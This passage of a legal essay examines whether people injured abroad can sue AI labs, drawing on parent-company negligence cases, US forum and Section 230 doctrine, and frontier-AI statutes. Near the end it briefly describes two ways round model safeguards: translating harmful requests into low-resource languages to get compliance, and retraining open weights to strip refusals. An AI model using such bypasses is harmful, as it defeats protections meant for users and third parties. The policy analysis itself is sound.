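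BHP classed Samarco internally as an "independent joint venture". In the High Court's *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited & Anor* (2025), Mrs Justice O'Farrell found that this label did not match the facts. BHP and Vale chose Samarco's board, and their people sat on committees that handled everything from dividends to detailed operations. BHP audited Samarco's technical risks, and it approved and helped to fund the expansion that sent more waste to the dam. The claimants called no factual witnesses, and relied on company documents and the cross-examination of BHP's current and former staff to make their case on control. Claimants rarely get such evidence before the dispute over jurisdiction is resolved.

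The judge held BHP strictly liable (without proof of fault) as a "polluter" under Brazil's environmental law, and also liable for fault under the Brazilian civil code. She rejected a claim that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder. According to Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*, both sides had agreed that Brazilian law applied. Brazil's environmental statute covers anyone directly or indirectly responsible for a polluting activity, which is wider than English negligence. The judgment shows what evidence can prove a parent's control, but it doesn't show that the Zambian claimants would have won under the *Vedanta* test.

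BHP asked to appeal, arguing that the judge had failed to engage with its case. The Court of Appeal refused permission on 6 May in *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor* (2026). English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, and appeal judges overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only when no reasonable judge could have reached them. A second trial, from late 2027 into 2028, will deal with compensation.

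The English suit is worth an estimated £36 billion, but nobody has yet received damages through it. The claimants' lawyers put their costs to the end of the first trial at £189 million. In the High Court's *Município de Mariana v BHP* (2026), O'Farrell called the costs "extraordinarily high" and declined to count some £117 million spent largely on signing up and advising claimants. She ordered an interim payment of £43 million (Gatehouse Chambers, *£189m Spent, £43m on Account*, 2026). *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation* (de Paoli and Trivedi, 2026) reports that two litigation funders then backed rival law firms in a fight for control of the case. In October, after more than fifty days of argument, the High Court kept the original firm (Parreiras, *Disputa de advogados de atingidos deixa conta milionária em Londres*, 2026).

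Much more money has come from Brazil. On 25 October 2024, four days after the London hearings opened, the companies signed a settlement with the Brazilian authorities worth 170 billion reais, or about £22 billion. Negotiations had run for years, so the English suit may not explain the timing. But anyone who takes compensation under the settlement must drop any claim abroad, which suggests the companies took the English case seriously. A BHP executive told the Associated Press that agreements signed in Brazil could remove nearly half the claimants from it.

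| Case | Years | Furthest ruling | Paid to claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chandler v Cape* (England) | Trial 2011, appeal 2012 | Parent liable | £120,000 |
| *Vedanta v Lungowe* (Zambia) | 2015–2021 | Jurisdiction | Undisclosed settlement |
| *Okpabi v Shell* (Nigeria) | 2015 onwards | Jurisdiction, then preliminary issues | No award at the preliminary stage |
| Nigerian farmers v Shell (Netherlands) | 2008–2022 | Subsidiary liable; parent owed a duty on leak detection | €15 million settlement |
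| *Nevsun v Araya* (Canada) | 2014–2020 | Claim could proceed | Undisclosed settlement |
| *Limbu v Dyson* (Malaysia) | 2022–2026 | Jurisdiction | Undisclosed settlement |
| BHP (Brazil) | 2018 onwards | Parents liable under Brazilian law | No damages yet |

### Harm done by somebody else's company

In *Limbu v Dyson*, 24 migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh sued two English Dyson companies and a Malaysian one in 2022. They had made parts for Dyson products in Malaysia, working for two local companies in factories Dyson did not own. They said they had suffered forced labour and, in some cases, detention and beatings, and their claim rested partly on how the Dyson group had managed its supply chain. The High Court decided in 2023 that Malaysia was the better place for the trial. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Limbu & others v Dyson* (2024), and in May 2025 the Supreme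 Court refused to hear Dyson's appeal.

The workers and Dyson settled in February 2026, before a judge could hold a planned trial of six sample claims. *Dhan Kumar Limbu and others v Dyson Technology Limited* (2026), a statement by the workers' law firm, Leigh Day, records that Dyson denied all liability. The settlement left open whether a company can be liable in negligence for what its supplier did. Before the case settled, A&O Shearman's *English courts take jurisdiction over Malaysian forced labour allegations* had observed that no English authority established such liability and that a trial could decide the point. The next chance to decide it may be a claim by 129 Burmese workers against Tesco over conditions at a clothing supplier in Thailand. IBTimes UK's *Workers Making Tesco Clothing Say They Worked 99-Hour Weeks* (2026) reports that the High Court has yet to decide whether that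 claim can proceed in England.

English law generally doesn't require anyone to stop a stranger from hurting a third person. One exception covers a defendant who had control over the wrongdoer. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders slipped away from the officers guarding them and damaged a yacht, and the House of Lords held that the government could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. Another exception covers a defendant who created a danger that someone else then turned into an injury.

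The widow of a Bangladeshi shipbreaker relied on that second exception in *Begum v Maran* (2021). Her husband had fallen to his death in 2018 while taking apart an oil tanker on a beach in Chattogram. She sued Maran, a London shipping company that had allegedly arranged to sell the tanker for scrap, through a middleman, for more than $16 million. She argued that a price that high made sense only if the ship was going to a South Asian yard with notoriously dangerous working conditions. The contract required the buyer to choose a safe yard, but she alleged that both sides knew the buyer would ignore this.

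The Court of Appeal refused to strike out the claim. It accepted that Maran had arguably created the danger by sending the ship to that beach, although an independent yard had employed the dead man and run the work. The judges considered the argument novel and did not say it would succeed at trial.

*Kalma v African Minerals* (2020) had gone to trial, and the claimants lost. A mining company in Sierra Leone had supplied the police with money, vehicles and accommodation, and officers then beat and shot at people during protests near the mine. The Court of Appeal held that the company owed the victims no duty of care. The judges did not think the company had created the danger by asking for police protection in a volatile situation. *Kalma* is probably the closer precedent for anyone who sells tools to a foreign police force.

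### Applying the test to a lab

A lab that runs a model on its own servers has firmer control over it than BHP had over the dam. BHP had to work through a co-owner, a board and several committees, whereas a lab's own staff decide what the model should refuse and can change those rules within hours. The parent usually does this work even where a foreign subsidiary signs the contracts, so the subsidiary's separate existence would be a poor defence under *Vedanta*. Where the lab serves customers itself, a claimant would not need the parent-company cases.

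That control covers harm that comes from the model's own answers. If a patient in Nairobi takes a dangerous dose of a drug because of a model's answer, the lab manages the activity that caused the injury. Its control is imperfect, since no engineer chose that answer and training reduces bad answers but doesn't eliminate them. In a negligence case, this affects the later question of whether the lab took reasonable care. A lab might owe the patient a duty and still win because it had tested the model properly.

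The police force that uses a model to track journalists is a harder case, because the arrest is what injures the journalist, and the lab has no part in managing arrests. The lab controls the model and can withdraw it. But it does not choose the police commanders the way BHP and Vale chose Samarco's board, or have custody of the officers the way the Home Office had custody of the boys in *Dorset Yacht*.

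The lab can't defend itself just by saying that a customer is not a subsidiary. Opinio Juris' *Implication of UK Supreme Court decision in Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019) notes that the Supreme Court relied on basic principles of negligence, and those apply whenever one company manages another's activity. But the lab manages too little of what the police do for this to help the journalist much. Dyson was a large buyer that its suppliers had to satisfy, whereas here the police force is the buyer.

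The remaining argument is that the lab created the danger. Maran's ship was almost bound to end up on a dangerous beach, while most customers who buy access to a general-purpose model never hurt anyone. An ordinary sale of access therefore looks safe from this kind of claim. A lab is more exposed if it adapts its model for persecution or keeps serving a customer it has good reason to think is a torturer. Maran no longer controlled the ship after selling it, but a lab that hosts its model generates each answer itself, so a claimant could argue that continued service is the lab's own act, not just a failure to stop someone else. No court in these cases has ruled on that argument, and *Kalma* suggests that judges would be cautious about it.

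Once a lab has installed the weights on the customer's machines, it resembles the ship's seller much more closely, and the claimant would have to show what the lab knew when it handed the weights over. If the lab released the weights openly, there may be no particular buyer it could have known about.

Frontier labs also publish usage policies that forbid certain kinds of surveillance and describe how they look for violations. Under *Vedanta*, a company that claims to supervise an activity and then doesn't may owe a duty to the people it affects. A usage policy is weaker evidence than Vedanta's publications, which concerned the company's own mines rather than its customers' conduct. The policy would matter more if the lab reviewed a customer's requests, found abuse and did nothing. A cautious lawyer might advise the lab to promise less and look less often, especially if courts relied heavily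 on published policies. A due diligence statute reduces that incentive by requiring companies to look for harm.

Two features of negligence law would limit these suits, even against a careless lab. First, a court can readily say that a mining company should have considered the villagers downstream, because they are an identifiable group, but a model's users might hurt anyone. Second, negligence law mainly compensates for bodily injury and property damage, so a person who loses a loan or a job because of a model's error would usually need a different legal basis.

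An English court would normally apply the law of the country where the injury happened, so the Nairobi patient's claim would depend on Kenyan law even if a London judge heard it. Courts in the United States and China do not have to follow *Vedanta*.

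## Could a person harmed abroad sue an AI company in its home courts?

People in Canada are already suing an American AI company in California. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June but had not told the police, and the killer had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI for negligence. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the number of claims at 37. These are ordinary tort claims, so the Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco* does not stop them.

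No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable, so two invented cases can help show where a suit like this might fail. In one, a woman in Nairobi asks a chatbot about her heart medicine, follows its advice to double the dose, and suffers kidney damage. In the other, a foreign police force feeds intercepted messages to a model, which identifies the man who runs an anonymous opposition account. The police arrest and torture him, and he later escapes abroad. The patient and the dissident each sue the lab in California, and in both cases the model ran on the lab's own servers.

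### What the patient agreed to

The patient probably accepted the lab's terms when she opened her account. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a user in Kenya contracts with the American company itself. Most Europeans contract with an Irish company instead. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* names one for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, though British users still contract with the American company. A European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* also names an Irish company.

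| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting company for a user in Kenya | OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Anthropic, PBC |
| Contracting company for the European Economic Area and Switzerland | OpenAI Ireland Ltd | Anthropic Ireland, Limited |
| Where the Kenyan user must take a dispute | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | State or federal court in San Francisco |
| Law that governs the Kenyan user's terms | California | California |
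| Limit on damages for the Kenyan user | $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is greater | $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater |

If the patient used ChatGPT and didn't opt out, she would have to take her claim to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling is final. OpenAI's terms provide for a hearing by video if possible, which would spare her a trip to California. But an arbitrator's ruling sets no precedent and usually stays private, so it would put much less pressure on the lab than a public judgment.

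A person harmed abroad could argue that she never agreed to the company's terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports a 2026 ruling that the sign-up and chat screens of Grok, xAI's chatbot, did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of a clause on where to sue. That ruling depended on the design of those screens, so a court might find another company's notice adequate.

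A court might not enforce the limit on damages, which would otherwise probably defeat a claim for kidney damage. Under both companies' terms, the limit applies only as far as the law allows, and California courts won't enforce a release from liability for gross negligence. They also won't enforce some releases for ordinary negligence in essential services such as hospital care, though it is unsettled whether a chatbot is that kind of service.

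The dissident has no contract with the lab, and the police force's contract with it does not bind him. He can therefore go straight to court, and no contract limits his damages.

### Would the judge send the case abroad?

Personal jurisdiction, a court's power over the particular defendant, is easy to establish for a lab headquartered in San Francisco. But an American judge may still dismiss the case under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens* if a foreign court is much better placed to hear it.

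The best-known example followed the gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984, which killed thousands of people. An Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. India's government sued Union Carbide in the United States, arguing that Indian courts could not cope with the case. But in 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the case to India, because most of the witnesses and records were there and India had the greater interest in the disaster. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had claimed.

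Two other decisions make the doctrine harder on foreigners. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's, and that a judge should not normally keep a case just because the foreign law is less generous. In 1991, in a case resembling the patient's, the California Supreme Court approved an order pausing suits by Norwegian and Swedish families over heart valves that a Californian company had designed and made, so that the families could sue in Scandinavia.

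OpenAI is relying on the doctrine against the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. As Weichel reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), the company says the case involves British Columbia's police, schools, gun laws and mental health services, and that these concerns outweigh California's general interest in regulating companies based in the state. OpenAI also argues that a California court can't compel much of the evidence about what caused the shooting, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

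Canadian news publishers faced the opposite argument when they sued OpenAI in Ontario for copyright infringement. According to Barry Sookman's website (2025), OpenAI argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it and that Ontario was the wrong place for the trial even if it did. Ontario's top court let the case proceed in November 2026, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). A company can honestly make both arguments, since the evidence in a copyright case is different, but foreign claimants will probably face a dispute over the forum wherever they sue.

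The patient has a better argument for keeping her case in California than the Bhopal victims had for keeping theirs in the United States. The people who trained her chatbot and decided how to test it work in California, while the Bhopal plant was in India. But her medical records and doctors are in Kenya, which has working courts that hear negligence claims.

If the lab argues that Kenya is a more convenient place for the trial, her strongest answer is the lab's own contract. Anthropic's terms require every dispute to be heard in San Francisco, and OpenAI's do the same for users who have opted out of arbitration. The US Supreme Court held in 2013 that people who agree to a court by contract give up the right to object that it is inconvenient. The lab could still argue that the public interest favours a trial in Kenya, but that argument rarely defeats such a clause.

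The dissident can't rely on a clause like that. He can argue that the alternative court must be a real one, and a judge is unlikely to make him sue in the country that tortured him. The lab might instead propose the courts of the country where he now lives, or promise to accept a trial somewhere else.

### Foreign law in an American court

A judge who keeps the case must decide which country's law applies. The patient's contract specifies California law, and California courts usually read such clauses broadly enough to cover related negligence claims. Under Anthropic's terms, users also waive any claims under other countries' laws.

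Without a contract, a California judge applies the law of whichever place's interests would suffer more if the court ignored its law. The judge may therefore decide the dissident's claim under the law of the country whose police tortured him.

Foreign law can also help a claimant, as the litigation against the banana company Chiquita shows. Chiquita had paid about $1.7 million to the AUC, a Colombian paramilitary group that murdered thousands of people, and pleaded guilty in 2007 to dealing with a terrorist organisation. Victims' families sued in the United States. An appeals court threw out their claims under the Alien Tort Statute in 2014, but their claims under ordinary Colombian negligence law survived. The trial judge refused to send the case to Colombia. In June 2024, seventeen years after the first suits, a Florida jury ordered Chiquita to pay about $38 million to the families of eight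 men.

The jurors found that Chiquita had not acted as a reasonable business would and that its help to the AUC had created a foreseeable risk of harm. People harmed abroad by an AI company could bring the same kind of claim, because an American court can in principle hear a negligence claim under any country's law.

Under the *act of state* doctrine, American courts generally refuse to declare invalid the official acts of a foreign government on its own territory. The dissident would have more trouble with this rule than the Colombian families did, because he is complaining about a police force, while the AUC was an illegal militia. He could answer that torture is not a valid official act, but the lab would say that the arrest was lawful under local law, which may require the police to identify opposition bloggers.

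### Section 230 and chatbot answers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has defeated many suits against American internet companies. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can sue whoever wrote the post but usually can't sue Facebook.

Two women from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, tested how far this protection goes when the victims are abroad. They alleged that Facebook's design had spread content that incited the destruction of their villages. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* describes their claims that Facebook was a defective product and that its owner, Meta, had been negligent. A trial judge dismissed the suit because they missed a two-year deadline.

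In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground. Judge Nelson held in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) that Section 230 protected Meta. *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, complains that the judges raised the issue themselves so that they could criticise the statute. Two of the three judges wrote separately to urge a narrower reading of Section 230, which the law firm Crowell thinks could reshape social media law.

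The women had also tried to avoid Section 230 by asking the court to apply California law to their claims and Burmese law to Meta's immunity, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Doe v. Meta and the Future of the Communications Decency Act* explains. The court refused. Internet Cases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* notes that the majority did not decide whether the Constitution would ever allow this, so a future plaintiff may try again. In May the women asked for a rehearing by eleven judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Curley's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (2026) reports that Meta was opposing that request in early June.

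A chatbot's answer differs from a Facebook post because the company's own model writes it. The statute does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. If the patient's chatbot composed the advice to double her dose, the lab is at least partly responsible for creating it. The lab would have a better defence if the chatbot had merely displayed a passage from somebody else's website.

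The leading rulings on chatbots have not answered this question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. Also in May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement. Neither Character.AI nor OpenAI had relied on Section 230.

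Both of those plaintiffs lived in the United States, but the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs live in Canada, so their suits could produce the first important rulings on a lab's duties to people abroad. Many more American cases are pending. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed to group twelve of them.

A lab that loses an early argument over Section 230 may also have to litigate for years before it can appeal. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of such rulings. This delay makes settling more attractive to the lab.

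Section 230 fits the dissident's case badly. The police supplied the messages, but the model inferred his identity. He is also complaining that the lab sold the police a tool, which has little to do with publishing.

### Duty and causation

The patient still has to show that the lab was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused her injury. The lab's best precedent may be a 1991 case in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But that publisher had neither written nor edited the book, whereas a lab trains the model that writes the answer and can test how it handles questions about drug doses.

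The lab would also point to its warnings. OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice, and the Georgia judge gave weight to similar warnings in the radio host's case. If the patient ignored a clear warning, a California jury could reduce her damages by her share of the blame instead of rejecting her claim. She would also need medical evidence that the extra pills damaged her kidneys, and the lab would ask whether her illness might have damaged them anyway.

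For the dissident, the most important precedent is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, a victim's American relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. They argued that the companies knew the group used their sites to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote that the companies had an arm's-length and largely indifferent relationship with the group, which used their sites like everybody else, and that failing to stop the group was not the same as consciously taking part in the attack.

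*Taamneh* interpreted an antiterrorism statute under which only Americans can sue, so it does not directly govern the dissident's claim. But the Court drew on general principles of aiding and abetting, and a California judge would probably find its reasoning persuasive. If the police force bought the same service as any other customer, the dissident would probably lose. The Court indicated that a company could still be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that an attack is foreseeable. The dissident's claim would be stronger, as in a negligence suit, if the lab had adapted its model for persecution or kept serving a known torturer.

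He would also have to show that the police would not have found him without the model. The police may have had informers, phone records and other software, and the lab would argue that these would have been enough.

### Who holds the evidence?

The patient has most of what she needs to start her case, including her conversation with the chatbot and her medical records. To prove the lab was careless, she also needs its test results and internal messages. American courts give plaintiffs unusually broad powers to demand such documents. In January 2026, for example, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give authors and news organisations 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026).

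Foreign privacy law may not keep such records secret either. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law, among other things, when it asked the judge in the Tumbler Ridge suits to seal the killer's conversations. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December the judge ordered most of them released, with exceptions for material about weapons. She noted that nobody from British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest and that the province opposed the sealing.

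The dissident needs evidence from an account that belongs to the police. He may not even know which company's model they used, and a plaintiff must describe a plausible claim before a court will order the other side to hand over its records. If he learned the name from a leaked contract or a defector, he could ask the lab for any records it had kept of the force's requests and the model's answers. He would still need to link those answers to his arrest, and an American court has no practical way to make a foreign police force explain how it found him. The Colombian families, by contrast, had Chiquita's guilty plea, which established the payments before their case reached a jury.

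### The patient's better chance

The patient is more likely to win. The lab itself supplied the words that hurt her, she has a copy of them, and the lab's terms make it hard for it to insist on a trial in Kenya. She could still lose on the warnings or the medical evidence. If she used ChatGPT, an arbitrator may decide her case in private.

The dissident suffered the more serious wrong, but he has to hold the lab responsible for what a government did, and the government and the lab control the evidence. His best hope is to prove that the lab adapted the model for the police or kept serving them after it knew about the torture. He is unlikely to get that proof without a whistleblower or an official investigation in the lab's home state.

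## Do statutes oblige AI companies to prevent harm abroad?

The patient and the dissident can sue a lab only after the harm has happened. A statute can require a lab to look for dangers before it releases a model, and can let officials demand the lab's records without waiting for a victim to sue. California, New York, the European Union and China have adopted AI rules since 2023 that do some of this. France, Germany and the EU also have *due diligence statutes*, which oblige large companies in any industry to look for, prevent and report human rights or environmental harm in their operations and business relations.

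### Where the AI statutes apply

| Statute | Does harm outside the territory count? | Does it cover a model offered only abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Yes | Probably, if the lab works in California |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Yes | Only if the lab develops or runs the model at least partly in New York |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Mostly not | Generally not |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | No | No |

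The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the same threshold as in the vetoed SB 1047. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. They must also publish a report with each new model, send state officials regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

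SB 53 has no clause about territory. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition does not mention where the victims live. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, again with no mention of place, so the text covers a model that a San Francisco lab sells only abroad. A judge might read in a territorial limit, since California courts also presume that statutes apply only within the state. But a San Francisco lab writes its framework and tests its models in California, so the presumption should rarely matter.

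New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, limits the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A lab could therefore avoid the act by training a model in California and selling it only abroad. But the major labs offer their main models in New York, and the act counts harm from any model it covers, wherever the harm occurs.

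The limit could protect the act from a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far a state may burden trade beyond its borders, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act mainly protects people in the EU. It covers companies that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. The EU is the home state for Mistral, a lab based in Paris, but the Act's duties on model developers would generally not apply if Mistral trained a model and offered it only outside the EU.

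Even when the act applies, it does little to address harm outside the EU. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred, so under this rule there is no authority to notify about an incident in Kenya.

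It is less clear whether the act covers a model that never goes on the market. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) gives four arguments that the act covers models a company uses only internally, along with the objections. If one of those arguments is right, Mistral might have duties under the act for a model that its own staff used in Paris, even if all its paying customers were abroad.

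China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese lab that served only foreigners would therefore have no obligations under the measures, and they do not cover injuries to foreign users.

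Britain has considered a frontier AI law that would take the opposite approach to SB 53. The experts whose advice Caputo and colleagues summarise proposed that it cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Such a clause would help Britain as a host state, but it would not help a Kenyan harmed by a British model.

### What the American statutes leave out

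SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have protected either the patient or the dissident. The patient is one injured person, and both laws apply only when more than 50 people are harmed or damage exceeds a billion dollars. People tortured the dissident, whereas the laws cover only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

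The dissident's best hope was a whistleblower. SB 53 protects lab employees who deal with serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. An engineer who revealed that the lab had adapted a model for a foreign police force would usually be reporting neither, unless the contract broke the lab's published framework. New York's act has no whistleblower protection, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

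Foreign governments may not learn much from the incident reports. California officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, a list that omits foreign governments. New York officials may share them with "other governmental entities", which could include a foreign regulator. Under both statutes, a lab that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither requires the authority to be American, so a lab that learned of such a danger in Nairobi would arguably have to warn the Kenyan police.

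Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's duties on safety frameworks and reports, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and its act expressly creates no right for victims to sue. These are small sums for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The fines matter less than the duty to do the testing and the public explanation a lab would have to give if it ignored its own framework.

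### Can companies export what Europe bans?

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. In 2026 the EU added bans aimed at non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. During negotiations on the original act, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* warned that legislators seemed ready to let companies export the technologies they were banning at home. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, calls the lack of an export ban a "dangerous loophole". After the 2026 amendments, EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still listed these exports as an issue awaiting attention.

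The critics read the act correctly. The bans cover placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service in the EU, and using it. A company that builds a system in Lyon and sells it to a ministry on another continent might do none of these. Legislators knew about this gap, since the European Parliament's 2023 version of the bill would have covered EU companies that sold the banned systems abroad, but the final act omits that clause.

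A European company might still break the act if it operated a banned system itself for a foreign client. The act covers users established in the EU and does not say that the use must take place there. The EU has separate export controls on some surveillance technology.

Closing the loophole would help less with frontier models than with purpose-built surveillance tools. General-purpose models are legal in Europe, so a foreign government could use Mistral's model for social scoring without Mistral having exported anything on the banned list. An export ban would apply if Mistral adapted the model for social scoring, but to cover an ordinary sale, legislators would have to regulate what the customer did afterwards.

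### One model for everyone

A duty to make a model safer during development can protect people abroad even if the statute doesn't mention them. Training a frontier model is very expensive, so labs usually train one and serve it in many countries. If SB 53 leads a lab to discover that its new model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and the lab trains the model to refuse, users in Nairobi and Los Angeles get the same refusal.

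TSMP's *California Dreaming* (2026), a commentary by a Singapore law firm, calls this the "Sacramento Effect". The firm argues that labs can't split their core models by market, just as carmakers don't build one car with airbags for Europe and another without them for Africa. The comparison is weak, because carmakers have done something very similar. In 2014 the safety organisation Global NCAP gave zero stars to a Volkswagen Polo sold in India without airbags, which were standard on the European version. Volkswagen then withdrew the version without airbags. A company may well leave out a safety feature that no law requires if the feature costs money and is easy to omit.

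A lab's safety measures are more likely to apply abroad if they are hard to vary by country. What a model learned in training is hard to change for each country. But the filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, and a lab can easily switch them off for one customer. It can also assign fewer people to investigate misuse in a small market, or offer fewer protections for children there.

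China's rules spread abroad in the same way, whether or not foreigners want them. Its 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek's R1 model, released with open weights in January 2025, tended to avoid or slant answers about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre even on machines outside China. A month later the American company Perplexity published a copy that it had retrained to answer such questions. Anyone with a model's weights can use the same method to remove its refusal to help with weapons, so users of open-weight models can undo restrictions that the home state requires.

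Custom versions are another weak point. In May 2025 OpenAI began offering foreign governments versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages and cultures. A month later Anthropic announced models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. Both offers could be responsible, but they show that labs vary their models for important customers.

SB 53 only partly covers customised models. A lab must publish a new report before it deploys a "substantially modified" version, but the lab sets the criteria for "substantial" in its own framework. A modest amount of extra training for a foreign police force might not qualify. A lab could also argue that a version built in California and used only abroad is a separate model outside New York's act. It is probably better to treat that version as the same model with small changes, but the act's text does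 not settle this.

The same model can be less safe for some foreign users. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and got GPT-4 to comply 79% of the time. Newer models may do better. SB 53 requires a lab to list the languages a model supports, but not to test its safeguards in each one.

### A federal duty of care

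Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by September 2026, and a June executive order offered labs only a voluntary programme of government testing. Senators were drafting a stronger bill, which Stan (2026) describes in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

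John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating the bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. As of 14 September the negotiators had published no text, though Cruz had said his committee might soon meet to amend and vote on a bill.

The draft's main rule, labeled a duty of care, appears to be a general duty to design products safely, not one owed to particular people as in *Vedanta*. Congress would have to decide who could enforce that duty. After *Cisco*, people hurt abroad could not count on a right to sue unless the bill expressly created one.

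A power to block releases could protect people abroad better than any damages claim, because it would apply before a model reached anyone. The bill would need to define "release" to include launches that occur only in other countries. The plan would also override state AI laws. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a law that counted only American casualties, people abroad would have less protection than they do now.

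### French and German due diligence law

Legislators wrote due diligence statutes with harm abroad in mind. France passed the first broad one in 2017, four years after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. The law covers companies in France that have at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each must publish and carry out a *vigilance plan* that identifies serious risks to human rights, health and the environment from its own activities and those of its subsidiaries, subcontractors and regular suppliers.

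Anyone with a sufficient interest can send the company a formal notice and, three months later, ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can also claim compensation, but they must prove that a proper plan would have prevented the harm. The original bill included fines of up to €10 million, or €30 million where a failure had caused damage. France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines because the duties were too vague for breaches to be punished.

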